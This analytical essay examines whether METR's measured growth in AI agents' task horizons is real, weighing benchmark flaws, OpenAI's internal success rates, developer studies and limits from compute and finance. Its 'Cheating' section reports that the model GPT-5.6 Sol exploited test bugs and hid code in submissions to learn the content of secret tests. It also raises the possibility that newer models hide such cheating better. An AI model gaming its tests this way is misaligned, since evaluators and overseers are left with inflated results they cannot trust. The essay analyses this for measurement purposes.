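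Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source programs. The best systems solved about a third of the problems in the summer of 2024 and about four fifths by the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, published an audit concluding that it no longer measured coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark as flawed.

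Problems seen in training raise the scores of newer models and make progress look too fast, while faulty tests limit the scores of the best models and make progress look as if it were levelling off. By OpenAI's figure, at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still score little more than 84%. A flat line just above 80% was therefore never good evidence of a plateau in ability. The 70-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues calculated from this benchmark was already doubtful because it relied on estimated human times, and these faults make it more so.

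OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, as a replacement. Scores on it also climbed quickly, and auditors then found broken tests in it too.

### Cheating

Of METR's results, the one for GPT-5.6 Sol has the largest known uncertainty. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol made trial submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests it would have to pass. Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A treatment between these extremes gave 71 hours.

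Suppose someone had used Sol to calculate a doubling time in June 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes seven months earlier.

| Sol's horizon | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 11 hours | 205 days |
| 71 hours | 57 days |
| more than 270 hours | less than 38 days |

The first result would have suggested that growth had slowed to its old pace of doubling every seven months, and the last would have suggested that it was more than twice as fast as METR had ever measured.

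Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for anyone who wants working software, since a program that only fools the tests is worthless. But it probably understates what Sol can do, because Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Discarding the runs with cheating could overstate Sol's ability, because models may cheat most on the tasks they can't solve, and removing those leaves an easier set.

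METR believes that how often a model cheats also depends on the instructions it receives, so two careful laboratories could test the same model on the same tasks and get very different horizons. METR can also rescore only the cheating it detects, so if newer models are better at hiding their cheating, the error will grow with each release.

### Which errors could account for the faster growth

Some of these errors have a known size, which makes it possible to compare them.

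| Source of error | Effect on the chart | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Timing outsiders instead of a project's maintainers | moves every point, if the ratio is the same at all lengths | 5 to 18 times, on a few repair jobs |
| Geometric mean instead of ordinary average | moves every point | about 25% |
| Mistake in the curve fitting | moves recent points | up to 20% |
| Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 | lowers old points and raises new ones | 2.4 times, between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
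| Scoring of cheating | moves the newest points | more than 24 times, for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The first two rows are reasons to distrust the hours on METR's vertical axis, but only the other three affect the measured growth rate. If the true horizon has kept doubling every seven months since GPT-4, the factor by which METR overstates it would have to have grown about 11-fold by the time METR tested GPT-6 Astra. An error as large as the fitting mistake and another as large as the change of suite, both in the same direction, would together account for less than threefold. Public solutions and training on similar problems could add an unknown amount.

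Of the sources of error whose size is known, only cheating could produce an 11-fold error by itself, and only if METR had counted the cheating runs as successes or missed most of them. How METR detected and scored cheating on TH2 therefore matters more to the 40-hour figure than the older dispute about which people it timed.

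## Whether better test results carry over to real software work

Even if METR corrected every error in its measurements, it could still know little about ordinary programming jobs, because its tasks are self-contained, come with complete instructions and are scored by a program. The newsletter Understanding AI contrasts these with tasks at work, which overlap, involve other people and have changing goals.

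A programmer asked to speed up a slow web page has to know which other teams rely on the code, why someone wrote an odd-looking function years ago, and whether customers would accept a faster page that shows slightly older data. The request includes none of this, and no test program can check all of it, so an AI agent could write excellent code that the company can't use.

Background knowledge also saves a lot of time. On repair jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale points out that agents did about as well on these jobs as METR's chart predicted only when METR used the contractors' times. By the maintainers' times, the agents' horizon was 5 to 18 times shorter. The blogger argues that people who know the code do most software work,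 so METR is measuring the wrong thing and should use tasks that need as much background knowledge as a normal job.

### A lower level or slower growth

Agents could be worse at real work than at tests, or their ability at real work could grow more slowly than their test results. Only slower growth affects whether progress is exponential, but people often infer it from evidence that agents are worse at real work.

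If the horizon on real work is always the same fraction of the test horizon, it follows the same curve some months later. For a gap of g times and a doubling time of D, the delay is

D × log₂ g

| Gap between tests and real work | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18 times | 15 months | 29 months |
| 33 times | 18 months | 35 months |
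| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

If the 100-fold gap between test results and real work stays constant and the fast pace of progress holds, real work is two years behind the tests, so the gap would not refute METR's chart.

A widening gap between test results and real work is more serious than a constant one. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months on tests and every five months on real work, it grows about 100-fold in two years on tests and about 28-fold on real work. Growth on real work would still be exponential, with a longer doubling time. Showing that it isn't exponential would require evidence that the doubling time on real work is getting longer, which takes measurements on at least three dates.

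### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence on real work comes from the AI companies' own staff. OpenAI published its first figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and updated them on 18 November in a second report with the same main title. The figures cover jobs that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents as part of their work, sorted by how long each would take a person.

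Success rates generally rose from January to July, according to the September report, but the agents needed a lot of help. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded involved at least one human intervention. The November report gives the share that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

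These rates are far below what METR's chart suggests. Under METR's formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 succeeds on about 90% of three-hour tasks and 84% of six-hour ones. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked ones in METR's original suite.

The results also vary greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI gives rates for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing the code that serves finished models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds rates for technical questions and for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports three broader categories for August to October.

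| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents do worst on several of the jobs that consist mainly of building software, even though programming is the field in which models do best on tests. One reason may be that monitoring jobs are shorter. The code that serves a model to millions of users is also large, specialized and connected to many other systems, so working on it requires much of the background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out. For a forecast about software engineering, the 25% and 43% are more relevant than the 79%.

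Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can show the size of the gap at Google but not whether the gap is growing.

### The claim that the gap is widening

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed argument from these data. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for researchers giving the agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

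Naam compares these with estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style 80% horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts that rely on it are badly misleading about current ability and future growth. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

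Naam's point about current ability is mostly right, but less of the 33-fold gap is new than it seems. He accepts that METR's times are for people unfamiliar with the project and that experts could be up to 10 times faster. Dividing by 10 reduces the gap to 3.3-fold, and using METR's own range of 5 to 18 reduces it to between 2-fold and 7-fold. OpenAI estimates the human times for its tasks instead of measuring them, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from expertise. Still, a careful reader of METR's 2025 paper should have expected a large part of the gap.

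The claim that the gap is growing has weaker support. According to Naam, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the capabilities index. The index has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. The forecasts that Naam criticizes therefore predict a single doubling from June to October. On a curve as flat as the one that OpenAI's October rates imply, a doubling of the horizon raises the success rate on tasks of about a quarter of an hour from roughly 72% to 80%. Whether the gap widened over those four months therefore depends on whether a rise of about eight percentage points occurred, and a modest change in what researchers asked for could easily hide it.

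OpenAI's rates from March to October cover a longer period and allow a comparison that doesn't require fitting a curve. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Unless researchers changed which tasks they gave the agents, the length of task that agents could complete at these success rates more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting METR's formula to the two task lengths gives a rough horizon for each month. The calculation treats every two-to-four-hour task as taking 2.8 hours and every four-to-eight-hour task as taking 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

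| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates therefore support very different conclusions about growth, depending on the success threshold used to measure the time horizon. At a 50% threshold, the horizon on real work grows somewhat more slowly than on METR's tests, where it doubled about every 3.6 months. At 80%, the horizon on real work hardly grows at all, much as Naam says.

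The 50% row is more reliable because it is close to the task lengths for which OpenAI gave rates. The 80% row comes from extending the curve down to tasks about a tenth as long. A slightly worse result on long tasks would therefore have made the agents look much better on short ones. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would have been under 8 months instead of 19. Rates for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes from the same series, with their sample sizes, would avoid this problem.

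An 80% horizon is also a poor guide to how useful an agent is. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a job that would take her three hours. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and she needs 20 minutes to check the result. If she does the job herself whenever the agent fails, she spends just under two hours on average, which saves about a third of her time. People can also split long jobs into short ones and step in when something goes wrong. This helps explain how agents with a 16-minute horizon can be so popular. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model.

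### Who chooses the tasks and who judges the results

METR gives every model the same tasks, but researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that these changes may account for part of the rise in success.

The change in the work given to agents could exaggerate progress. As researchers learn what agents do well, they may assign them more of that work. From January to August, OpenAI saw notable increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs writing serving code, increasing monitoring from a tenth to half of these jobs raises the average success rate from 30% to 52%, without any improvement in the agents.

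Changes in which tasks people give agents could also hide progress. OpenAI's researchers increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the added length, but not for tasks being vaguer or needing more judgment. A three-hour task that nobody would have given an agent in January is probably harder than the three-hour tasks that people did give agents then.

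A small rise in the share of requests that no agent could complete, whatever their length, can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. The table shows the effect of different shares on a model with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Requests that no agent could complete | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| none | 1 hour |
| 10% | 27 minutes |
| 15% | 12 minutes |
| 20% | none |

If the share of faulty requests stays at 15%, the measured horizon is about a fifth of the real one and grows at the same pace. If the share rises from 10% to 15% because researchers become more ambitious, the measured horizon falls by more than half even though the model is just as good. Naam's adjustment corrects for faulty requests at a single time. To support a claim about growth, it would also have to account for changes in their share.

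METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR scores its tests with programs, whereas OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify the outcome of each session. In the September report, OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could determine. This probably excludes many tasks where the quality of the work is hard to judge, and agents are weak at those tasks. Some of the remaining successes may not be real either, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

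In one respect, however, the November report's standard is stricter than what people expect of a colleague. A new employee who asks one good question about an ambiguous request and then does the job well has succeeded, but OpenAI's headline rates include only work the agent finished on its own. METR's tasks largely avoid this issue because their instructions are complete.

OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so a chart that joins them would mix different measures. The September report needs careful reading even on its own. One chart in *Research acceleration* averages the whole period from January to July, according to a reply on LessWrong. A horizon from that chart describes the agents of about April, so comparing it with a forecast for July would make the gap look larger than it was.

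OpenAI's data are strong evidence of a large gap between test results and real work, but only weak evidence that the gap is widening. The best estimate of the doubling time on its real tasks is five months at 50% success, which is longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than the seven months METR found in 2025. This estimate relies on success rates for only two months and a changing set of tasks, so it could easily be off by a couple of months in either direction.

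### Code that passes the tests

A *maintainer*, someone responsible for a shared program, normally has to accept a proposed change before anyone can use it. The proposed change is called a *pull request*, and accepting it is called *merging*. Maintainers check whether the change works. They also check whether others will be able to understand it, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it breaks something that the tests don't cover.

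METR asked maintainers to review AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source programs. The maintainers rejected about half of them, METR reported in a March 2026 note, "Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged...". A model that scores 80% on the benchmark may therefore produce solutions that maintainers would accept for only about 40% of the problems.

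The result means that the tests leave out a large part of what programmers have to get right. The rejected half of the agents' work isn't necessarily worthless, because maintainers reject human work too, and people can usually revise a rejected first version after reading the comments.

This affects the level of METR's curve much more obviously than its growth. If maintainers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, then at METR's 50% horizon an agent produces acceptable code a quarter of the time. The 25% horizon for acceptable code is therefore the same length as METR's 50% horizon, and it doubles just as often. (The 50% horizon for acceptable code is zero, because an agent would have to pass the tests every time.)

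The curve would exaggerate growth only if maintainers rejected an increasing share of passing code as models improved. This could happen because developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a model can get better at this without writing cleaner code. But a stronger model also takes more of the surrounding program into account, which should make its changes easier to accept. METR could find out which effect is larger by giving the same maintainers solutions from several generations of models, without telling them which model wrote each one.

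### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026 METR tested models on work that no program can score. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes the kind of judgment that senior engineers and researchers need. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and make the test hard enough to be informative but not impossible.

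Although the count of useful designs was zero, METR found improvement on a finer scale. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

The choice of scale matters here for the same reason as with the 80% horizon. If a design is useful only when its author gets ten things right, a model that improves from four to eight still scores zero. Its score could rise quickly over the next year, even though its skill had been improving all along. A zero on such a test is therefore strong evidence that people are still needed now, but it is little help in predicting how long they will be.

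METR can't calculate a doubling time from ratings like "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The people who judge the work may disagree, and their standards may rise as they get used to better models.

METR has also tried a task in between, one that is open-ended but easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Beyond that budget, the person becomes cheaper than the agent. The measure counts the cost of labor, running the agent and computing power for experiments.

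The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have made 82 improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that don't work.

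Six models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, were random noise. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

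METR estimates that $3,300 pays for about 21 hours of human work on the speedrun. For the best model, that is much closer to METR's time horizons for 2026 than to Naam's 16 minutes, even though the work is real and skilled volunteers had already found the easy improvements. The difference is probably due to how easy the result is to check. An agent can try many ideas, time each one and keep what works, but there is no similarly simple test of whether a program is clear and maintainable. However, this is a single task, and METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

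### Whether developers work faster

Another way to measure AI's effect on real work is to test whether programmers finish sooner with it. METR did this in a randomized controlled trial of experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With early-2025 tools, they took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

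The result became famous because the same models were improving quickly on benchmarks. The people studied knew their code very well and the agent did not, so it helped only if it saved them more time than they spent explaining the task and correcting its work. The tools are also more than a year and a half old now, so the result shouldn't be used as evidence about current ones.

METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states that more recent models probably speed developers up meaningfully. It also explains why the trial no longer gives reliable numbers.

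Some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the saving on the other seven is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

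Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time for each task misleading. Someone who used to do three one-hour tasks in three hours might now start all three together and finish them in an hour and a half. Each task would take 50% longer, but the developer would do twice as much work per hour.

Both problems get worse as agents improve, because people become less willing to work without them and run more of them at once. A series of such trials would therefore increasingly understate progress. The change from a slowdown in early 2025 to a probable speedup a year later is consistent with real ability growing along with test results, but it is too imprecise to give a rate. METR is trying other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

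### From more code to more software

If agents do more real work, the amount of finished software should increase. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that they merged about twice as much work with AI. Merged work is better evidence than a benchmark score because somebody decided to put it into a real program. But twice as many merged changes don't necessarily have twice the value, especially if people submit smaller or less important changes because code is easier to write.

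Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of new software versions by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Programmers do much besides writing code, and this could explain most of the difference. If writing code is a share s of the work behind a release and AI makes it k times as fast, total output grows by a factor of

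1 / (1 − s + s/k)

An increase of 180% makes k equal to 2.8. If s is 0.36, output grows by a factor of 1.3, as in the study. With the same s, even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%, because deciding what to build, reviewing it and dealing with users would take as long as before. (The 180% is an upper figure, so the fit is only an illustration.)

The time horizon could therefore keep doubling while releases barely increased. Agents could still be getting better at programming, but someone who cares about the economic effects of AI might reasonably say that the test results had failed to carry over. The 56% limit would disappear if agents learned to do the rest of the work, and OpenAI's high rates for analysis and communication suggest that agents already do some of it.

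Epoch AI measured output at OpenAI by studying 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, the company's programming agent. It had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each merged pull request without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier.

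Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently, and longer contributions aren't necessarily more valuable. Language models may also overestimate the human effort behind code just because it is long, and this error would grow if newer agents write longer programs.

All three studies are consistent with AI having greatly increased the amount of code. Two compare output with and without AI, and the third compares two dates, so none can show whether the increase is exponential. Testing that would require repeating the same measurement with several generations of models.

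### The data that would settle it

A company could settle much of this dispute by testing every new model on the same random sample of its engineers' tasks, including tasks they never gave to an agent. It would save each task with a copy of the code as it stood at the time. If success rates rose more slowly than on METR's tests, engineers handing over harder work could not explain the difference.

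The company would have to keep the tasks out of its training data and time some of its own engineers on them, so that task lengths were measured rather than estimated. People who know the code would judge the results without knowing which model produced them, mainly by whether they would merge the change. They should also record how many interventions a model needed, since an agent that asks one sensible question is very different from one that gets stuck and needs help every half hour.

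A sample of 500 separate tasks would be enough to show within a year whether an agent's horizon on real work was doubling every 3.6 months or every five. After a year, the faster pace would put the agent about 0.9 doublings ahead. On a curve as flat as OpenAI's in October, that is a difference of about 10 percentage points in the success rate on tasks near the horizon, while chance would typically move the rate measured on 500 tasks by about 2 points. Measuring the 80% horizon reliably would also take several hundred tasks of under half an hour.

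METR would have to test the same models on its own suite so that both horizons are measured, whereas Naam's argument compares a measurement with an extrapolation. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed near its present level through 2027, real work would follow METR's curve with a delay of a year or two. If the ratio doubled every year at several companies, forecasts of real work based on METR's curve would need a longer doubling time.

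## Whether computing power and training methods can keep up the pace

While the time horizon grew exponentially, AI companies multiplied their computing power, spending and research staff. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the horizon depends on these inputs, companies must keep multiplying them to hold the doubling time constant, and each multiplication costs far more than the one before.

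### How a compute slowdown would affect the horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this dependence into a forecasting model. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the compute. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power, and improvements get harder to find as they go. If training and experiments receive constant shares of a company's research computing, then in the long run

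growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + a/b) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. The ratio a/b is the one from the research feedback loop, with experiments in place of labor. If γ and a/b are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which makes its doubling time twice as long. (These are logarithmic rates, so half the growth rate of something that quadruples every year is a doubling every year.)

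Whitfill and his co-authors estimated γ from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes trained with the same algorithms. Within a family, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, so γ is about 0.45. The relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which probably left the largest one short of data. The researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

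They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for a/b at OpenAI. With that value, a company that quadruples its compute every year doubles the time horizon of its models every 6.8 months, close to the seven months in METR's 2025 paper.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In those projections, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests.

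The slowdown delays distant goals most because halving the growth rate doubles the time remaining when it begins. A goal that was one year away at that point is delayed by one year, and a goal ten years away is delayed by ten. Horizons have grown faster since the paper appeared, so the same slowdown would now delay many goals by much less. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and halves the growth rate in January 2028.

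| Goal | Doubling time at first | Steady growth | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work year, 50% success | 3.6 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| One work year, 80% success | 3.6 months | early 2029 | early 2030 |
| One work year, 50% success | 7 months | end of 2029 | end of 2031 |
| One work year, 80% success | 7 months | spring 2031 | summer 2034 |

The model assumes that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so even a million automated researchers would not speed it up. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research, and Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would fail once such a loop began. If human researchers are added to the model as a second input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The flattening among the largest models has a larger effect if it is real and continues, raising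 the delay to a one-week horizon in the paper's forecast from two years to seven.

### How much of the growth comes from algorithms

Whitfill and his co-authors also used the paper's figure for γ to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. They calculated how much the two together must have improved to produce the growth in METR's horizons. They then subtracted the known growth in training compute and attributed the remainder, an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year, to algorithms.

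Tadepalli took his 46% share for software from this work. The figure fits training compute that grows about 4.4-fold a year:

log 3.5 / (log 3.5 + log 4.4) ≈ 0.46

His range of 31% to 71% is wide because the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. He also uses "algorithms" loosely, to cover everything that lengthened horizons without appearing in the compute figures, including better training data and reinforcement learning.

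Other estimates of algorithmic progress, most of which Tadepalli collected, measure different things and disagree accordingly.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Compute needed to train a model that reaches a given time horizon | 3.5-fold |
| Compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on science questions | 3.2-fold |
| Compute needed to train a language model of given quality | 2.7-fold |
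| Compute needed to train an image classifier of given accuracy | 2.5-fold |
| Training improvements for language models whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 1.1-fold |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on the amount of compute. Most of the gain from better algorithms therefore depended on companies also training much larger models.

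This makes the 46% a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. The horizon would then double about every 15 months if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, but about every 17 years if only the gains that don't depend on scale continued. Neither extreme is likely, since companies would redirect their research, but the gap between them is a good reason not to assume that algorithmic progress would continue independently of growth in compute.

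### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

Since 2024 the horizon has grown much faster than the compute model predicts. Under that model, a company would have to increase its compute about 14-fold a year to double the horizon every 3.6 months, but OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. The leading explanation is still that companies have expanded reinforcement learning. The compute used for it can grow faster than a company's total compute only for a while.

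Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fourfold a year. It can increase the compute for reinforcement learning 40-fold in the first year, to 10% of the total, and 40-fold again in the second, to 100%. In the third year, reinforcement learning compute can grow only fourfold, as fast as the total. The company keeps the ability it gained, but it has no more compute to shift to reinforcement learning.

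The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this limit is close. He estimates that a company needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times as much computing power on each answer. Increases of that size were possible only because companies started with so little reinforcement learning, and he expects them to become impractical soon.

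His estimate comes largely from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing results on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computing per answer, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second rise is roughly half as steep, so matching the first would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that this is too little data to support such a large number. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one. When OpenAI trained o1, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost, so its researchers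 had little reason to make it efficient.

METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling is evidence against the view that the gain was nearly exhausted. Reinforcement learning may still take a modest share of training compute, or its methods may have improved enough to make up for slower growth. AI may also be doing more of the research. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations are right because the companies don't publish how they divide their training compute.

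A one-time shift is still the best explanation for the 2024 change in pace, and it implies that the pace will eventually drop. If compute is still quadrupling every year by then, the new doubling time would be around seven months under the model from Whitfill et al.

### Chips, money and power

OpenAI ended 2023 with 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity, 2024 with 0.6 and 2025 with 1.9. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates the 2025 figure to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its data-center capacity, about fourfold a year compared with threefold.

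Spending on compute was still rising quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. It tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

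OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the chip industry expands the world's supply.

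The compute model gives a rough estimate of how this would affect the horizon. The table assumes that the present doubling time depends on compute growing fourfold a year.

| Growth of a company's compute per year | Doubling time, if now 3.6 months | Doubling time, if now 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 4.5 months | 8.8 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 10.6 months |
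| 2-fold | 7.2 months | 14 months |

If AI computing power grew only as fast as the chip industry, progress would therefore slow noticeably but not stop. Epoch AI similarly argues that if a slowdown came around 2029, companies could still train new models on a fixed number of chips, and the chips would keep improving.

To avoid that slowdown, the whole industry would have to grow faster, which soon becomes extremely expensive. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies, the *hyperscalers*, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. Quadrupling compute every year would require spending to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of the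 world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Lenders haven't held back the growth in computing power so far. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the program. Investors lent $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease, and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of that. The investors charged 8.5% interest on the part without Broadcom's support and 5.75% on most of the rest.

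Such deals rely on rapid revenue growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Its compute spending grows at about the same pace. If revenue grew by only 50% a year, lenders would have much less reason to finance another tripling of compute spending. The hyperscalers also have less spare cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the capital spending of five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

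Electricity will become harder to get if growth continues. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, and capacity then grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI alone would need almost 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030. All the AI chips in the world now draw tens of gigawatts. Individual data centers have kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

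AI companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. The Epoch Brief summarizes an estimate that the world's capacity to supply *tokens* (the pieces of text that models read and write) grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. A company could therefore quadruple its total compute while the part it uses for training and experiments, which is what matters in the compute model, grows much more slowly.

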